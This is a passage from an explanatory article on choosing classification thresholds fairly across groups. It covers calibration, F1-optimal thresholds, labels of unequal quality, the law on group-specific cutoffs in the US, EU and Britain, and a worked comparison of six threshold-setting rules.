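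best threshold = (best F1) / 2

The best attainable F1 is 0.83 in group A and 0.64 in group B. For calibrated scores, the F1-optimal threshold is half the best attainable F1, so the best thresholds are about 0.41 and 0.32. They differ even though the scores are perfectly calibrated and the ROC curves are identical, so a difference in F1-optimal thresholds does not by itself show that anything is wrong with the scores.

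F1 cannot exceed 1, so the best threshold on calibrated scores cannot exceed 0.5. If a search returns 0.7, the scores around 0.7 are too high. The reason may be harmless, since developers often give rare positives extra weight in training, which pushes scores up. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with their chest radiograph models. A small validation set can also give a result slightly above 0.5 by chance. If no case scores between 0.45 and 0.55, for example, every threshold in that gap gives the same F1, and the software may report any of them.

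Comparing each group's best threshold with half its best F1 is a better check of calibration than looking for a threshold below 0.5, which uncalibrated scores can also produce.

### A much lower threshold for the darkest skin

*Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (Stothers et al., 2025) tested group-specific thresholds on photographs of psoriasis. The task was to classify each pixel as diseased or not. The paper measured success by the Dice score, which is F1 computed over pixels. The score equals twice the overlap between the predicted and true diseased areas, divided by the sum of the two areas.

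The study used 754 images, which a dermatologist sorted by Fitzpatrick type, a scale of skin tone from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The researchers trained three neural networks without information about skin tone. They then tried thresholds from 0.001 to 0.99 on a tuning set and kept the best one overall and the best one for each skin type. The optima for types I to V lay close to the overall optimum, but type VI needed a much lower threshold. These are the results for type VI on separate test images:

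| Network | Dice at overall threshold | Dice at type VI threshold | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.475 | 0.590 | 24% |
| ResU-Net | 0.556 | 0.656 | 18% |
| SETR-small | 0.535 | 0.594 | 11% |

The result about F1 helps explain this. With its own thresholds for each skin type, U-Net's Dice scores ranged from about 0.56 to 0.66, with type VI in the middle at 0.59. If the pixel scores had been calibrated in every group, the best thresholds should all have been around 0.3, and type VI should not have stood out. More likely, the networks gave diseased areas on very dark skin scores that were too low. This reasoning is approximate because it assumes that Dice pools all of a group's pixels, and it uses test results to judge thresholds chosen on other images.

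The gains are large but are based on very little data. The collection has 16 images of type VI skin, and the split of 30% for training, 30% for tuning and 40% for testing leaves about five for choosing the threshold and six for testing it. Because all three networks used the same photographs, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used different ones.

Dice also fell for some other groups, from 0.691 to 0.657 for type IV with U-Net and from 0.593 to 0.561 for type V with ResU-Net. A group's own best threshold cannot do worse than the overall one on the tuning images, so these losses on the test images suggest overfitting. A single threshold would probably have been better for types I to V, whose optimal thresholds were close together.

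### Poorer ranking within a group

No threshold can take a group above its own ROC curve. Suppose a fourth group reaches a recall of 0.60 at a false positive rate of 0.10, and its scores follow normal curves as before. Lowering its threshold until its recall matches group A's 0.80 raises its false positive rate to 0.24, more than twice A's. Thresholds can match both rates only by making A's results worse.

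AUROC summarizes how well a model ranks cases, but two ROC curves can have the same area and still cross, so it is safer to compare the curves over the range of false positive rates that the system will use. Pooling test cases from several sites can also be misleading. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all their hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 of the 117 models, but it did not differ significantly in any model within each of the two hospitals that recorded race. Their results for age look more like a real ranking problem, because AUROC differed significantly between age bands in 64 models even within hospitals.

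Recalibration does not help with ranking either. *Beyond Global Metrics* (2025), a study of systems that detect voice disorders, found that calibrating each group separately worked better than using one calibration for everyone, sometimes by a wide margin. Yet the normalised cross-entropy stayed above 0.9 in all groups but one. On the usual definition, a value of 1 is no better than giving everyone the base rate. The recalibrated scores more accurately reflected how little the system could distinguish between people.

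Maximising F1 can hide a classifier's poor ranking of cases within a group. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a classifier gives every case the same score, flagging everybody maximises expected F1. A group whose cases are ranked very poorly may therefore get a threshold so low that nearly everyone is flagged, which a team could mistake for generous treatment. Comparing the group's F1 with 2p / (1 + p), the F1 from flagging everybody at base rate p, would reveal the poor ranking.

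The fitting remedies are more training cases from the group, features that carry information about it, or a different model.

### Labels of unequal quality

All four plots are based on the assumption that the labels are correct. If the labels are wrong more often in one group, the plots will make those errors look convincingly like a different problem.

Consider 1,000 people of whom 200 are truly positive. The classifier flags 160 of them and 80 of the 800 negatives. Now suppose that the records miss a quarter of the true positives, regardless of score:

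| | True value | Value measured on faulty labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 15% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Measured recall stays the same because the positives that remain in the records are a random sample of all positives. The other measures get worse because 40 correct flags now count as false alarms. The scores also look too high on a calibration plot. Someone who trusts the plot will lower the group's scores or raise its threshold, and will then find fewer true cases in a group whose cases are already under-recorded.

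Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove a general version of this. If past decision-makers wrongly recorded some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified, thresholds that equalise recall on the faulty labels also equalise it on the true ones, though both groups' thresholds end up too high. Thresholds that equalise the false positive rate on the faulty labels do not equalise it on the true ones. In their experiments with credit scores, the gap in false positive rates grew from less than 0.01 with correct labels to about 0.04 with faulty ones. If unqualified members of the advantaged group were instead recorded as qualified, thresholds that equalise the false positive rate on the faulty labels also equalise it on the true ones, but those that equalise recall generally do not.

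These results depend on the errors being unrelated to the score. If doctors and the classifier overlook the same unusual symptoms, the missing cases will mostly have low scores, and measured recall will be higher than true recall.

Label errors could also have contributed to the chest radiograph results, because a finding counted as absent if the records did not mention it. Unrecorded findings would raise a group's measured false positive rate, but random omissions would not explain why recall was so much lower for young Hispanic or Latino patients.

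Detecting bad labels requires information from outside the dataset. A team can have experts relabel a random sample from each group without seeing the scores or the original labels, or compare the labels with a more direct measure of the outcome. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a US health-risk system used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. Black patients had lower scores than equally ill white patients. Comparing the scores with illness reveals this gap, which a comparison with cost alone could easily miss.

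Automated diagnosis is not a safe substitute for human investigation. Roy and colleagues built a tool to determine whether a performance gap comes from features that stand in for group membership or from disagreement over labels. On synthetic data, it classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When they gave it the wrong list of stand-in features, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was at fault and gave no warning.

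### Recalibrating scores or moving thresholds

If ranking and labels are sound but one group's scores are too low, a team can either correct the scores or lower the threshold for that group. For a single decision with known costs, the two are equivalent. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best threshold on miscalibrated scores is the score at which the group's calibration curve crosses the threshold implied by the costs. If the costs imply a threshold of 0.20, and people in one group who score 0.12 actually have a 20% risk, then using 0.12 for that group flags the same people as correcting its scores and using 0.20. This requires only that true risk rises steadily with the score.

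Recalibration is usually better when staff see the score itself or use it for several decisions, because each separate threshold corrects only one decision. Recalibration requires enough labelled cases to estimate the calibration curve over the whole range of scores that matters, whereas setting a single threshold only requires the curve to be accurate near that threshold.

Recalibration is less suited than group-specific thresholds to equalizing error rates. It makes a score of 0.30 mean the same in every group, but it does not make recall or false positive rates equal, as groups A and B showed. Roy and colleagues compared the two methods on 16 simulated disease-prediction tasks, measuring the gaps between groups in recall and false positive rate and taking the larger. Group-specific thresholds reduced this gap in all 48 runs on held-out data, by an average of 0.285. Platt scaling, which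 fits a logistic curve to turn scores into probabilities, gave better calibration when fitted to each group separately, but it reduced the gap in only 19 of the 48 runs. The data were synthetic, so the effect sizes may not carry over to real patients, but the difference between the methods is what the theory predicts.

Pfohl and colleagues prefer calibrated scores with a threshold based on the consequences of each kind of error, and argue that forcing equal error rates usually leaves patients worse off. They assume that outcome labels are equally accurate in every group and that there is enough treatment for everyone above the threshold. If either assumption fails, or if a team has decided that equal recall matters in its own right, the case for moving thresholds is stronger.

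Like separate thresholds, recalibrating by group can give different decisions to people with the same original score, so it raises the same question of whether groups may be treated differently.

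## Deciding whether groups may have different thresholds

A team should settle whether it may treat groups differently before it tunes anything, because the answer determines what data the running system needs.

To apply group-specific thresholds, a system needs each person's group label when it makes the decision. A lender would have to ask every applicant's ethnicity, or guess it, and decide what to do with people who refuse to answer or who belong to two groups. With a shared threshold, only the validation and test sets need group labels, and these labels can come from a sample of people who agreed to provide them. Deciding early also matters because a team will struggle to judge impartially whether separate thresholds are acceptable once it has seen them halve a gap.

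### The case for one standard

The best argument for treating groups alike is about risk rather than scores. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at Facebook, defines the implied threshold as the share of cases scoring exactly at the decision threshold that are actually positive. It measures how likely a case has to be positive before the system acts. If scores are calibrated, the implied threshold equals the decision threshold.

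Their example is a doctor choosing which patients should have chemotherapy. The doctor considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless treatment, so by the cost rule given earlier, anyone whose risk of cancer is above 20% should be treated.

| Risk of cancer | Women: patients (cancers) | Men: patients (cancers) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | Don't treat |
| 1 in 6 | 6 (1) | 12 (2) | Don't treat |
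| 1 in 4 | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | Treat |
| 1 in 2 | 10 (5) | 6 (3) | Treat |

This policy misses 2 of the 9 cancers among women (22%) and 3 of the 7 among men (43%), which looks unfair to men. But to find more of the men's cancers, the doctor would have to treat the men with a one-in-six risk. That would mean 10 needless courses of chemotherapy to catch 2 cancers, or five per cancer, and the doctor had judged more than four to be too many. Treating fewer women would also narrow the gap, but it would harm women without helping any man.

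Conversely, whoever sets a threshold of t on calibrated scores is acting as if a miss were (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. In the earlier example, groups A and B had calibrated scores, and matching B's recall to A's required lowering B's threshold from 0.50 to 0.14. Doing so means treating a miss as about six times as bad as a false alarm in B, but only equally bad in A. A team might have good reasons to believe this, but it should have to state them.

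Bakalar and colleagues raise two further objections to equal error rates, both drawn from removing abusive posts. First, a group's false positive rate depends partly on how many plainly harmless posts its members write, such as birthday greetings, because these count in the denominator even though no system would remove them. Second, bad actors could manipulate the error rates by flooding the site with blatant harassment that is easy to catch. This would raise their group's measured recall, and the system would have to be more lenient towards the group's other posts to keep recall equal across groups.

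They want equal implied thresholds only where each kind of error does the same harm in every group. If the cancer were more aggressive in women, women should have a lower threshold, even though this would widen the gap in missed cancers.

### The case for separate thresholds

A shared decision threshold can hold groups to different standards. Group C in the earlier example is identical to group A except that the classifier scores everyone in it half a standard deviation too low. A person scoring at the shared threshold has a 52% chance of being positive in A and a 75% chance in C. If a positive classification leads to treatment, the shared threshold disadvantages people in C, because they have to be at much higher risk to be treated.

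In *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023) call a classifier "marginal outcome fair" if cases right at the threshold have the same chance of a positive outcome in every group. If a classifier fails this test, a team can raise the threshold for one group, lower it for another, or do both. When scores and outcomes vary smoothly, some set of thresholds will pass the test without changing the overall share of positive classifications. DiCiccio and colleagues accept that different thresholds may seem unfair, but defend them as equivalent to recalibrating each group's scores.

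Another argument for separate thresholds is that an error may do more harm in one group than in another, even when the scores are sound. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of criminal justice, where designers might count a false positive as worse for groups that tend to face harsher penalties later because of a criminal record. The team would then be deliberately applying different standards, and the strength of its argument would depend on the evidence of extra harm.

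### Calibration and labels decide most of the argument

Apart from that last argument, both sides broadly want people at the same true risk to get the same decision. They disagree about whether the scores are calibrated within groups. If they are, a shared threshold achieves this goal and separate thresholds undermine it. If they are not, separate thresholds are needed.

The team should measure the chance of a positive near the threshold in each group. Precision doesn't measure this, because it averages over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. Few cases score exactly at the threshold, so the estimate has to use nearby cases. Simply averaging them tends to give too low a figure when positives are rare, because more of them lie below the threshold than above it. Bakalar and colleagues instead fit a line to the nearby cases, giving the closest ones the most weight, and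 use the line's value at the threshold.

Repeated records from the same people can badly distort this measurement. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups with 50,000 records each, then added 10,000 records from ten people. When they treated all the records as independent, the group that had seemed disadvantaged now seemed advantaged. Counting each person once restored the original result.

Missing outcomes also make it harder to choose thresholds. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has outcomes only for those it accepted. It can estimate the effect of a stricter threshold from its own records, but has to extrapolate to predict the effect of a looser one. DiCiccio and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold in steps and testing again, or loosening it temporarily to observe the effect.

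Faulty labels can distort this test, as they can a calibration plot. Suppose borderline cases in two groups both have a true risk of 20%, but the records miss a quarter of one group's positives. The measured risk in that group is 15%, so it seems to face the easier standard. Raising its threshold until the measured risk is 20% would hold its members to a true risk of about 27%, creating the unfairness that the test was supposed to detect. If labels are this unreliable in one group, neither side can show that its thresholds apply the same standard.

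Human judgement can introduce the same problem into the labels. Bakalar and colleagues compare reviewers' labels with an expert's to estimate the implied threshold that reviewers apply to each group's posts. The method assumes that the evidence reviewers see follows two bell curves, one for harmless posts and one for abusive posts. It can mislead if many posts are truly ambiguous.

### Employment and credit law in the United States

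The clearest ban on separate thresholds is in American employment law. Under section 703(l) of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the main federal law against job discrimination, an employer may not "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for" or otherwise change the results of employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this section in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 in response to "race norming", in which government employment services ranked candidates on an aptitude test only against others of their own racial group.

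The ban on adjusting scores appears to cover recalibration by group as well, so an employer cannot avoid it by relying on the mathematical equivalence that DiCiccio and colleagues describe. Greater accuracy does not justify an adjustment either, because business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination under section 703(k)(2). An employer that finds its scores are too low for women should therefore fix the test, or stop using it, before considering a lower cutoff for women.

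There is some room to argue that thresholds may differ by sex. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court considered an FBI fitness test that required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women. It held that fitness standards may differ if they reflect physiological differences and place an equal burden on both sexes. This reasoning resembles the argument from calibration, but courts have not decided whether it extends to a classifier's scores. They also have not decided whether software that ranks CVs counts as an employment test under section 703(l).

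Using group data to choose one shared threshold raises a different legal question from setting a separate threshold for each group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing the results by race. But the Court said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to make it fair to everyone. A shared threshold chosen before any real candidate is scored therefore looks much safer than one changed afterwards. Courts have not decided whether tuning a threshold on group-labelled validation data is always permissible.

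In credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed Regulation B, which implements the Act, so that from July 21, 2026 it no longer recognises claims based on a policy's unequal effects. The regulation still prohibits treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, as KPMG notes in *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*.

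Separate thresholds by race or sex therefore remain very risky for American lenders. A lender that used Ying and Thomas's threshold of 0.65 for women and kept 0.50 for men would refuse a man with a score of 0.60 and lend to a woman with the same score. Age is a partial exception, because Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use it as long as being 62 or older does not count against an applicant.

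The new rule faces at least two lawsuits. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes one that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed on October 29, 2026. The plaintiffs also object to new limits on special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers unequal effects.

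### Limits on American public bodies

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection further restricts public bodies. A government that classifies people by race must show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few policies meet this standard. Classification by sex needs a very persuasive justification, while classification by age usually needs only a rational one.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a score from COMPAS, the reoffending tool discussed earlier. The score took account of sex, which the court accepted because it made the prediction more accurate. The defendant had argued that this violated due process, and the court did not rule on equal protection. A public body that wanted separate thresholds by sex would probably make the same argument about accuracy. Good calibration evidence might not be enough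 to justify separate thresholds by race, and the US Supreme Court has not ruled on a case about thresholds.

### The American dispute over unequal results

Separately, a *shared* threshold may be unlawful because it gives groups unequal results, which American law calls disparate impact. Section 703(k) of Title VII provides for such claims in employment. If a selection practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, a claimant can win by identifying a suitable alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. That alternative could be a different shared threshold that selects equally capable staff with less disparity.

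Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, 2025, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination*). It tells federal agencies to give enforcement low priority. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

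An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so section 703(k) is still law and workers can still sue. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general maintained in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that federal and state protections against disparate impact remain enforceable. But according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, the order also asks the US attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides state laws on disparate impact, and that question could end up in court.

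The order reduces the federal pressure to make results more equal but leaves the bans on treating people differently in force. In the fourteen states, an employer could still face a claim over one badly chosen threshold.

### The European Union

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The Act does not specify whether precision, recall or any other metric should be equal across groups. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) criticise the Act for setting neither minimum requirements nor priorities among its goals. They argue that where the law sets no priority, a developer who makes trade-offs between these goals deliberately and carefully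 should count as fair enough.

Article 10(5) lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

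A shared threshold fits those conditions well because the provider can delete the labels after tuning and testing it. Group-specific thresholds fit them badly because the system would need every new person's ethnicity for as long as it ran. The EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on this. The Act originally applied Article 10 to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this and extending the permission to other AI systems. Anyone relying on Article 10(5) should check which version is in force.

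Data protection law can also restrict group-specific thresholds. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing sensitive data without a specific exception, such as explicit consent. Article 22 forbids basing significant, fully automated decisions on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The GDPR does not list sex or age as sensitive data, so thresholds based on them raise fewer privacy problems.

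Using different thresholds for different groups can be discriminatory. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exemption that had let insurers use actuarial data to set different premiums for men and women. The ruling suggests that good statistics will not always justify a threshold based on sex.

The European standards bodies are also drafting prEN 18283, a standard on managing bias in AI systems. Following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only once the standard is final and listed in the EU's Official Journal, so following the draft does not give a team that presumption.

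### Britain

The Equality Act 2010 distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, which arises when a rule that applies to everyone puts a group at a disadvantage. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination if the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. It generally cannot justify direct discrimination unless the characteristic is age, and good intentions are no defence. A person who is turned down with a score that would have been enough for someone of another ethnicity has an obvious claim of direct discrimination.

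An organisation might answer it in three ways. First, section 23 requires the people compared to be in materially similar circumstances, and an organisation could argue that two people with equal scores but different true risks are not. Second, section 158 allows proportionate "positive action" to overcome a group's disadvantage. For recruitment and promotion, the narrower section 159 lets an employer favour someone only over a candidate who is no better qualified, and does not let the employer do so routinely, as an automatic lower threshold would. Third, the Act permits treating disabled people more favourably. British courts have not settled how the first two arguments apply to a classifier's thresholds.

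British data protection law distinguishes testing from making decisions even more clearly than EU law does. Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about a particular person.

Public bodies may have to monitor their classifiers for bias. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached its equality duty because it had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

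### When the system cannot use group membership

If the law prohibits separate thresholds, or people's groups will be unknown when the system is used, the simplest option is to tune a shared threshold on a labelled sample. This can change the balance between false positives and false negatives, but it does not correct scores that are too low for one group.

Improving the scores may fix the cause of a difference between groups. If a skin classifier scores dark skin too low, developers can add training images or correct for photo brightness. A hospital whose scanners produce different scores can calibrate each scanner separately. Neither remedy requires knowing anyone's ethnicity when the decision is made. But a measured feature can act as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and using a postcode this way could easily lead to a discrimination claim. Setting thresholds for clusters of similar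 people, as in Ying and Thomas's experiment, carries the same risk.

The team could also send everyone who scores close to the threshold to a human reviewer. If one group's scores are slightly too low, many of the people this pushes below the threshold will still be close enough to it to be reviewed. Reviewers have biases too, so the team should check the reviewers' decisions by group.

Some organisations infer group membership, for example from names and addresses. Bakalar and colleagues warn that inference is likely to produce far more mistakes than asking people, and that its effect on fairness measurements is unclear, especially if the mistakes are related to the classifier's errors. Inferred groups may still be good enough for a rough check of overall gaps, ideally alongside a smaller sample of people who stated their group. They are a poor basis for deciding which threshold applies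 to a person, since someone could be refused because of what a program guessed from their surname.

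## Six rules for setting the threshold, compared on one example

Once a team knows whether groups may have different thresholds, it can use one of six simple rules to choose the values. This section compares them. One rule gives each group its own threshold, and the other five give all groups the same one.

All six rules need a measure that peaks somewhere between the lowest and highest thresholds. Recall is unsuitable because the lowest threshold always gives the highest recall. The rules use F1 in this example, but they also work with accuracy or any other measure that has such a peak.

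### How each rule works

The team starts with labelled validation data and a fixed list of candidate thresholds. For each group, it calculates F1 at every candidate threshold. The threshold with the highest F1 is the group optimum. The team should decide beforehand how to break ties, because a small group can easily have the same F1 at several thresholds. The next step depends on the rule.

- Group-optimal: each group keeps its own optimum.
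- Overall-optimal: the team pools all the cases, ignoring groups, and gives everyone the threshold that maximises F1 on the pooled data.
- Mean: everyone gets the average of the group optima, with each group counted once.
- Median: everyone gets the middle optimum, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of groups is even.
- Minimum: everyone gets the lowest group optimum.
- Maximum: everyone gets the highest group optimum.

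Group-optimal thresholds give each group the best F1 that its scores allow on the data used to choose the thresholds. But they can be used only where the system is allowed to use group membership.

The overall-optimal rule makes sense if the only aim is the best total result. It needs no group labels, and a team that tunes its threshold without thinking about groups will end up using it.

The mean and median are compromises for a team that must use a shared threshold but doesn't want the largest group to determine it. Under the minimum rule, no group's threshold is above its own optimum, so the classifier misses fewer true cases but makes more false positives. This suits a classifier used to offer help. The maximum rule has the opposite effect and suits a classifier used to impose penalties.

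Software has offered rules similar to the first two for years. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google program that sets either a single threshold or one for each group, based on the weight given to false positives relative to false negatives. If the weights are equal, it maximises accuracy. It can also equalise certain measures across groups, but has no option for the mean, median, minimum or maximum.

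If each type of error had a fixed cost and scores were calibrated within each group, all six rules would give the same threshold, because every group would then have the same cost-minimising threshold, as Cruz and Hardt proved. The rules can give different thresholds here because F1 does not put a fixed cost on each error, and the same score may correspond to different probabilities in different groups.

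### The worked example

No published study appears to have compared all six rules on the same data, so this section uses an example with invented counts. Its groups A, B and C are not the ones in earlier sections. Group A has 1,000 people, of whom 400 are truly positive, so its base rate is 40%. Group B has 400 people and 80 positives (20%), and group C has 200 people and 50 positives (25%).

The table gives true positives and false positives at each threshold, followed by F1.

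| Threshold | A: TP/FP | A: F1 | B: TP/FP | B: F1 | C: TP/FP | C: F1 | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 399/500 | 0.614 | 74/90 | 0.607 | 48/60 | 0.608 | 0.613 |
| 0.2 | 396/420 | 0.651 | 64/40 | 0.696 | 45/34 | 0.698 | 0.661 |
| 0.3 | 392/340 | 0.693 | 54/26 | 0.675 | 41/20 | 0.739 | 0.694 |
| 0.4 | 384/260 | 0.736 | 44/16 | 0.629 | 35/13 | 0.714 | 0.722 |
| 0.5 | 372/190 | 0.773 | 34/10 | 0.548 | 29/8 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
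| 0.6 | 352/128 | 0.800 | 24/6 | 0.436 | 22/5 | 0.571 | 0.746 |
| 0.7 | 320/70 | 0.810 | 14/3 | 0.289 | 15/3 | 0.441 | 0.731 |
| 0.8 | 240/30 | 0.716 | 6/1 | 0.138 | 8/1 | 0.271 | 0.623 |

The group optima are 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C. Their mean is 0.4 and their median is 0.3. On the pooled data, F1 is highest at 0.6. These are the results for the six rules:

| Rule | Threshold | F1 in A | F1 in B | F1 in C | Between-group standard deviation of F1 | Pooled F1 | Accuracy |
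|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-optimal | A 0.7, B 0.2, C 0.3 | 0.810 | 0.696 | 0.739 | 0.047 | 0.783 | 0.853 |
| Overall-optimal | 0.6 | 0.800 | 0.436 | 0.571 | 0.150 | 0.746 | 0.831 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.736 | 0.629 | 0.714 | 0.046 | 0.722 | 0.778 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.675 | 0.739 | 0.027 | 0.694 | 0.732 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.651 | 0.696 | 0.698 | 0.021 | 0.661 | 0.676 |
| Maximum | 0.7 | 0.810 | 0.289 | 0.441 | 0.219 | 0.731 | 0.839 |

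Group-optimal thresholds have the highest pooled F1 and accuracy. The minimum rule has the smallest spread in F1 but also the lowest pooled F1 and accuracy. The mean rule has almost the same spread as group-optimal thresholds, but its pooled F1 is 0.06 lower.

The maximum rule gives the most accurate of the five shared thresholds, although it finds only 14 of the 80 true cases in B. B has so few true cases that missing most of them barely affects accuracy across all 1,600 people.

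### Which errors each rule produces

Most of the difference between the rules does not show up in F1. The next table gives recall, the false positive rate and precision for groups A, B and C in that order, followed by the total errors across all three groups.

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Missed cases | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-optimal | 0.80, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.117, 0.125, 0.133 | 0.82, 0.62, 0.67 | 105 | 130 |
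| Overall-optimal | 0.88, 0.30, 0.44 | 0.213, 0.019, 0.033 | 0.73, 0.80, 0.81 | 132 | 139 |
| Mean | 0.96, 0.55, 0.70 | 0.433, 0.050, 0.087 | 0.60, 0.73, 0.73 | 67 | 289 |
| Median | 0.98, 0.68, 0.82 | 0.567, 0.081, 0.133 | 0.54, 0.68, 0.67 | 43 | 386 |
| Minimum | 0.99, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.700, 0.125, 0.227 | 0.49, 0.62, 0.57 | 25 | 494 |
| Maximum | 0.80, 0.18, 0.30 | 0.117, 0.009, 0.020 | 0.82, 0.82, 0.83 | 181 | 76 |

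In this example, group-optimal thresholds produce fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than the overall-optimal threshold, so a team that is free to use them would have no reason to prefer the overall-optimal one. The overall-optimal threshold also misses 70% of the true cases in B but only 12% of those in A.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of rule. The maximum rule has by far the largest spread in F1, but its precision is almost the same in all three groups. A team that wanted to equalise precision would rank the maximum rule first and group-optimal thresholds last.

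### How the minimum rule narrows the spread

The minimum rule improves no group's F1 compared with group-optimal thresholds. B's F1 stays the same, C's falls by 0.041 and A's falls by 0.159. The standard deviation therefore falls from 0.047 to 0.021 entirely through levelling down.

A team that has to use a shared threshold should instead compare the minimum rule with the overall-optimal rule, and the minimum rule looks better in that comparison. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.2 raises F1 by 0.26 in B and by 0.13 in C. Those gains alone would reduce the standard deviation from 0.150 to 0.049. It falls further, to 0.021, because A's F1 drops from 0.800 to 0.651.

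This rule makes the classifier much worse for A. It flags 816 of the 1,000 people in A, and 420 of those flagged are truly negative. A's F1 is 0.651, not far above the 0.571 that would result from flagging everybody.

The groups' error rates also remain very different. The false positive rate is 70% in A and 12.5% in B, so the classifier is more than five times as likely to flag a truly negative person in A as in B. Recall is 0.99 in A and 0.80 in B.

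The median rule is probably a better compromise in this example. Its standard deviation is only slightly higher, at 0.027, and its worst group has an F1 of 0.675, compared with 0.651 under the minimum rule.

Low shared thresholds tend to narrow gaps in recall because a group whose recall is already near 1 has little left to gain. *Fairness Theatre* gives a real example from a Canadian college, where a positive classification predicts that a student will complete their programme. Lowering the shared threshold raised recall from 0.921 to 0.948 for domestic students and left it at 0.981 for international students, which nearly halved the gap. But among domestic students who did not complete their programme, the share wrongly classified as positive rose from 44% to 50%, and those students would not appear on an adviser's list for help.

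The results by sex were less encouraging. The gap in recall between women and men narrowed slightly, from 0.035 to 0.028, while the gap in false positive rates stayed at about 0.16.

### Why F1 still differs under group-optimal thresholds

In the worked example, group-optimal thresholds nearly equalise both error rates across groups, but F1 still ranges from 0.696 to 0.810. Most of that difference is because F1 depends on the base rate, which differs between groups. If groups B and C had the same recall and false positive rate as group A, their F1 would be 0.706 and 0.744, and the between-group standard deviation would be 0.043 instead of 0.047.

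A team that looked only at the spread in F1 might therefore choose the minimum rule over group-optimal thresholds, replacing nearly equal error rates with very unequal ones.

Separate thresholds can have a similar effect on real data. Hwang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, followed 96 people with unstable ankles for two years and predicted who would injure the ankle again. They chose thresholds to maximise the Youden index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. Their main model ranked people about equally well within each sex, but 57% of the men and 28% of the women reinjured the ankle.

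With one threshold for everyone, recall was 0.93 for men and 0.62 for women. The study's summary measure, the larger of the gaps in recall and false positive rate, was 0.38. Separate thresholds for men and women reduced it to 0.16. Hwang and colleagues tested each threshold on people whose data they had not used to choose it, so the improvement is not simply due to overfitting.

The evidence is limited because only 13 women had a reinjury, so correctly identifying one more or one fewer of them changes recall for women by almost 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals for the two gaps, 0.21 to 0.67 and 0.04 to 0.43, overlap considerably. In two other models, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.14 and from 0.23 to 0.20.

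The Youden index does not depend on the base rate, so if two groups have the same ROC curve, maximizing the index gives the same point on the curve for both. F1 varies with the base rate, so the nearly equal error rates in the worked example are partly luck.

### A case in which the ranking reverses
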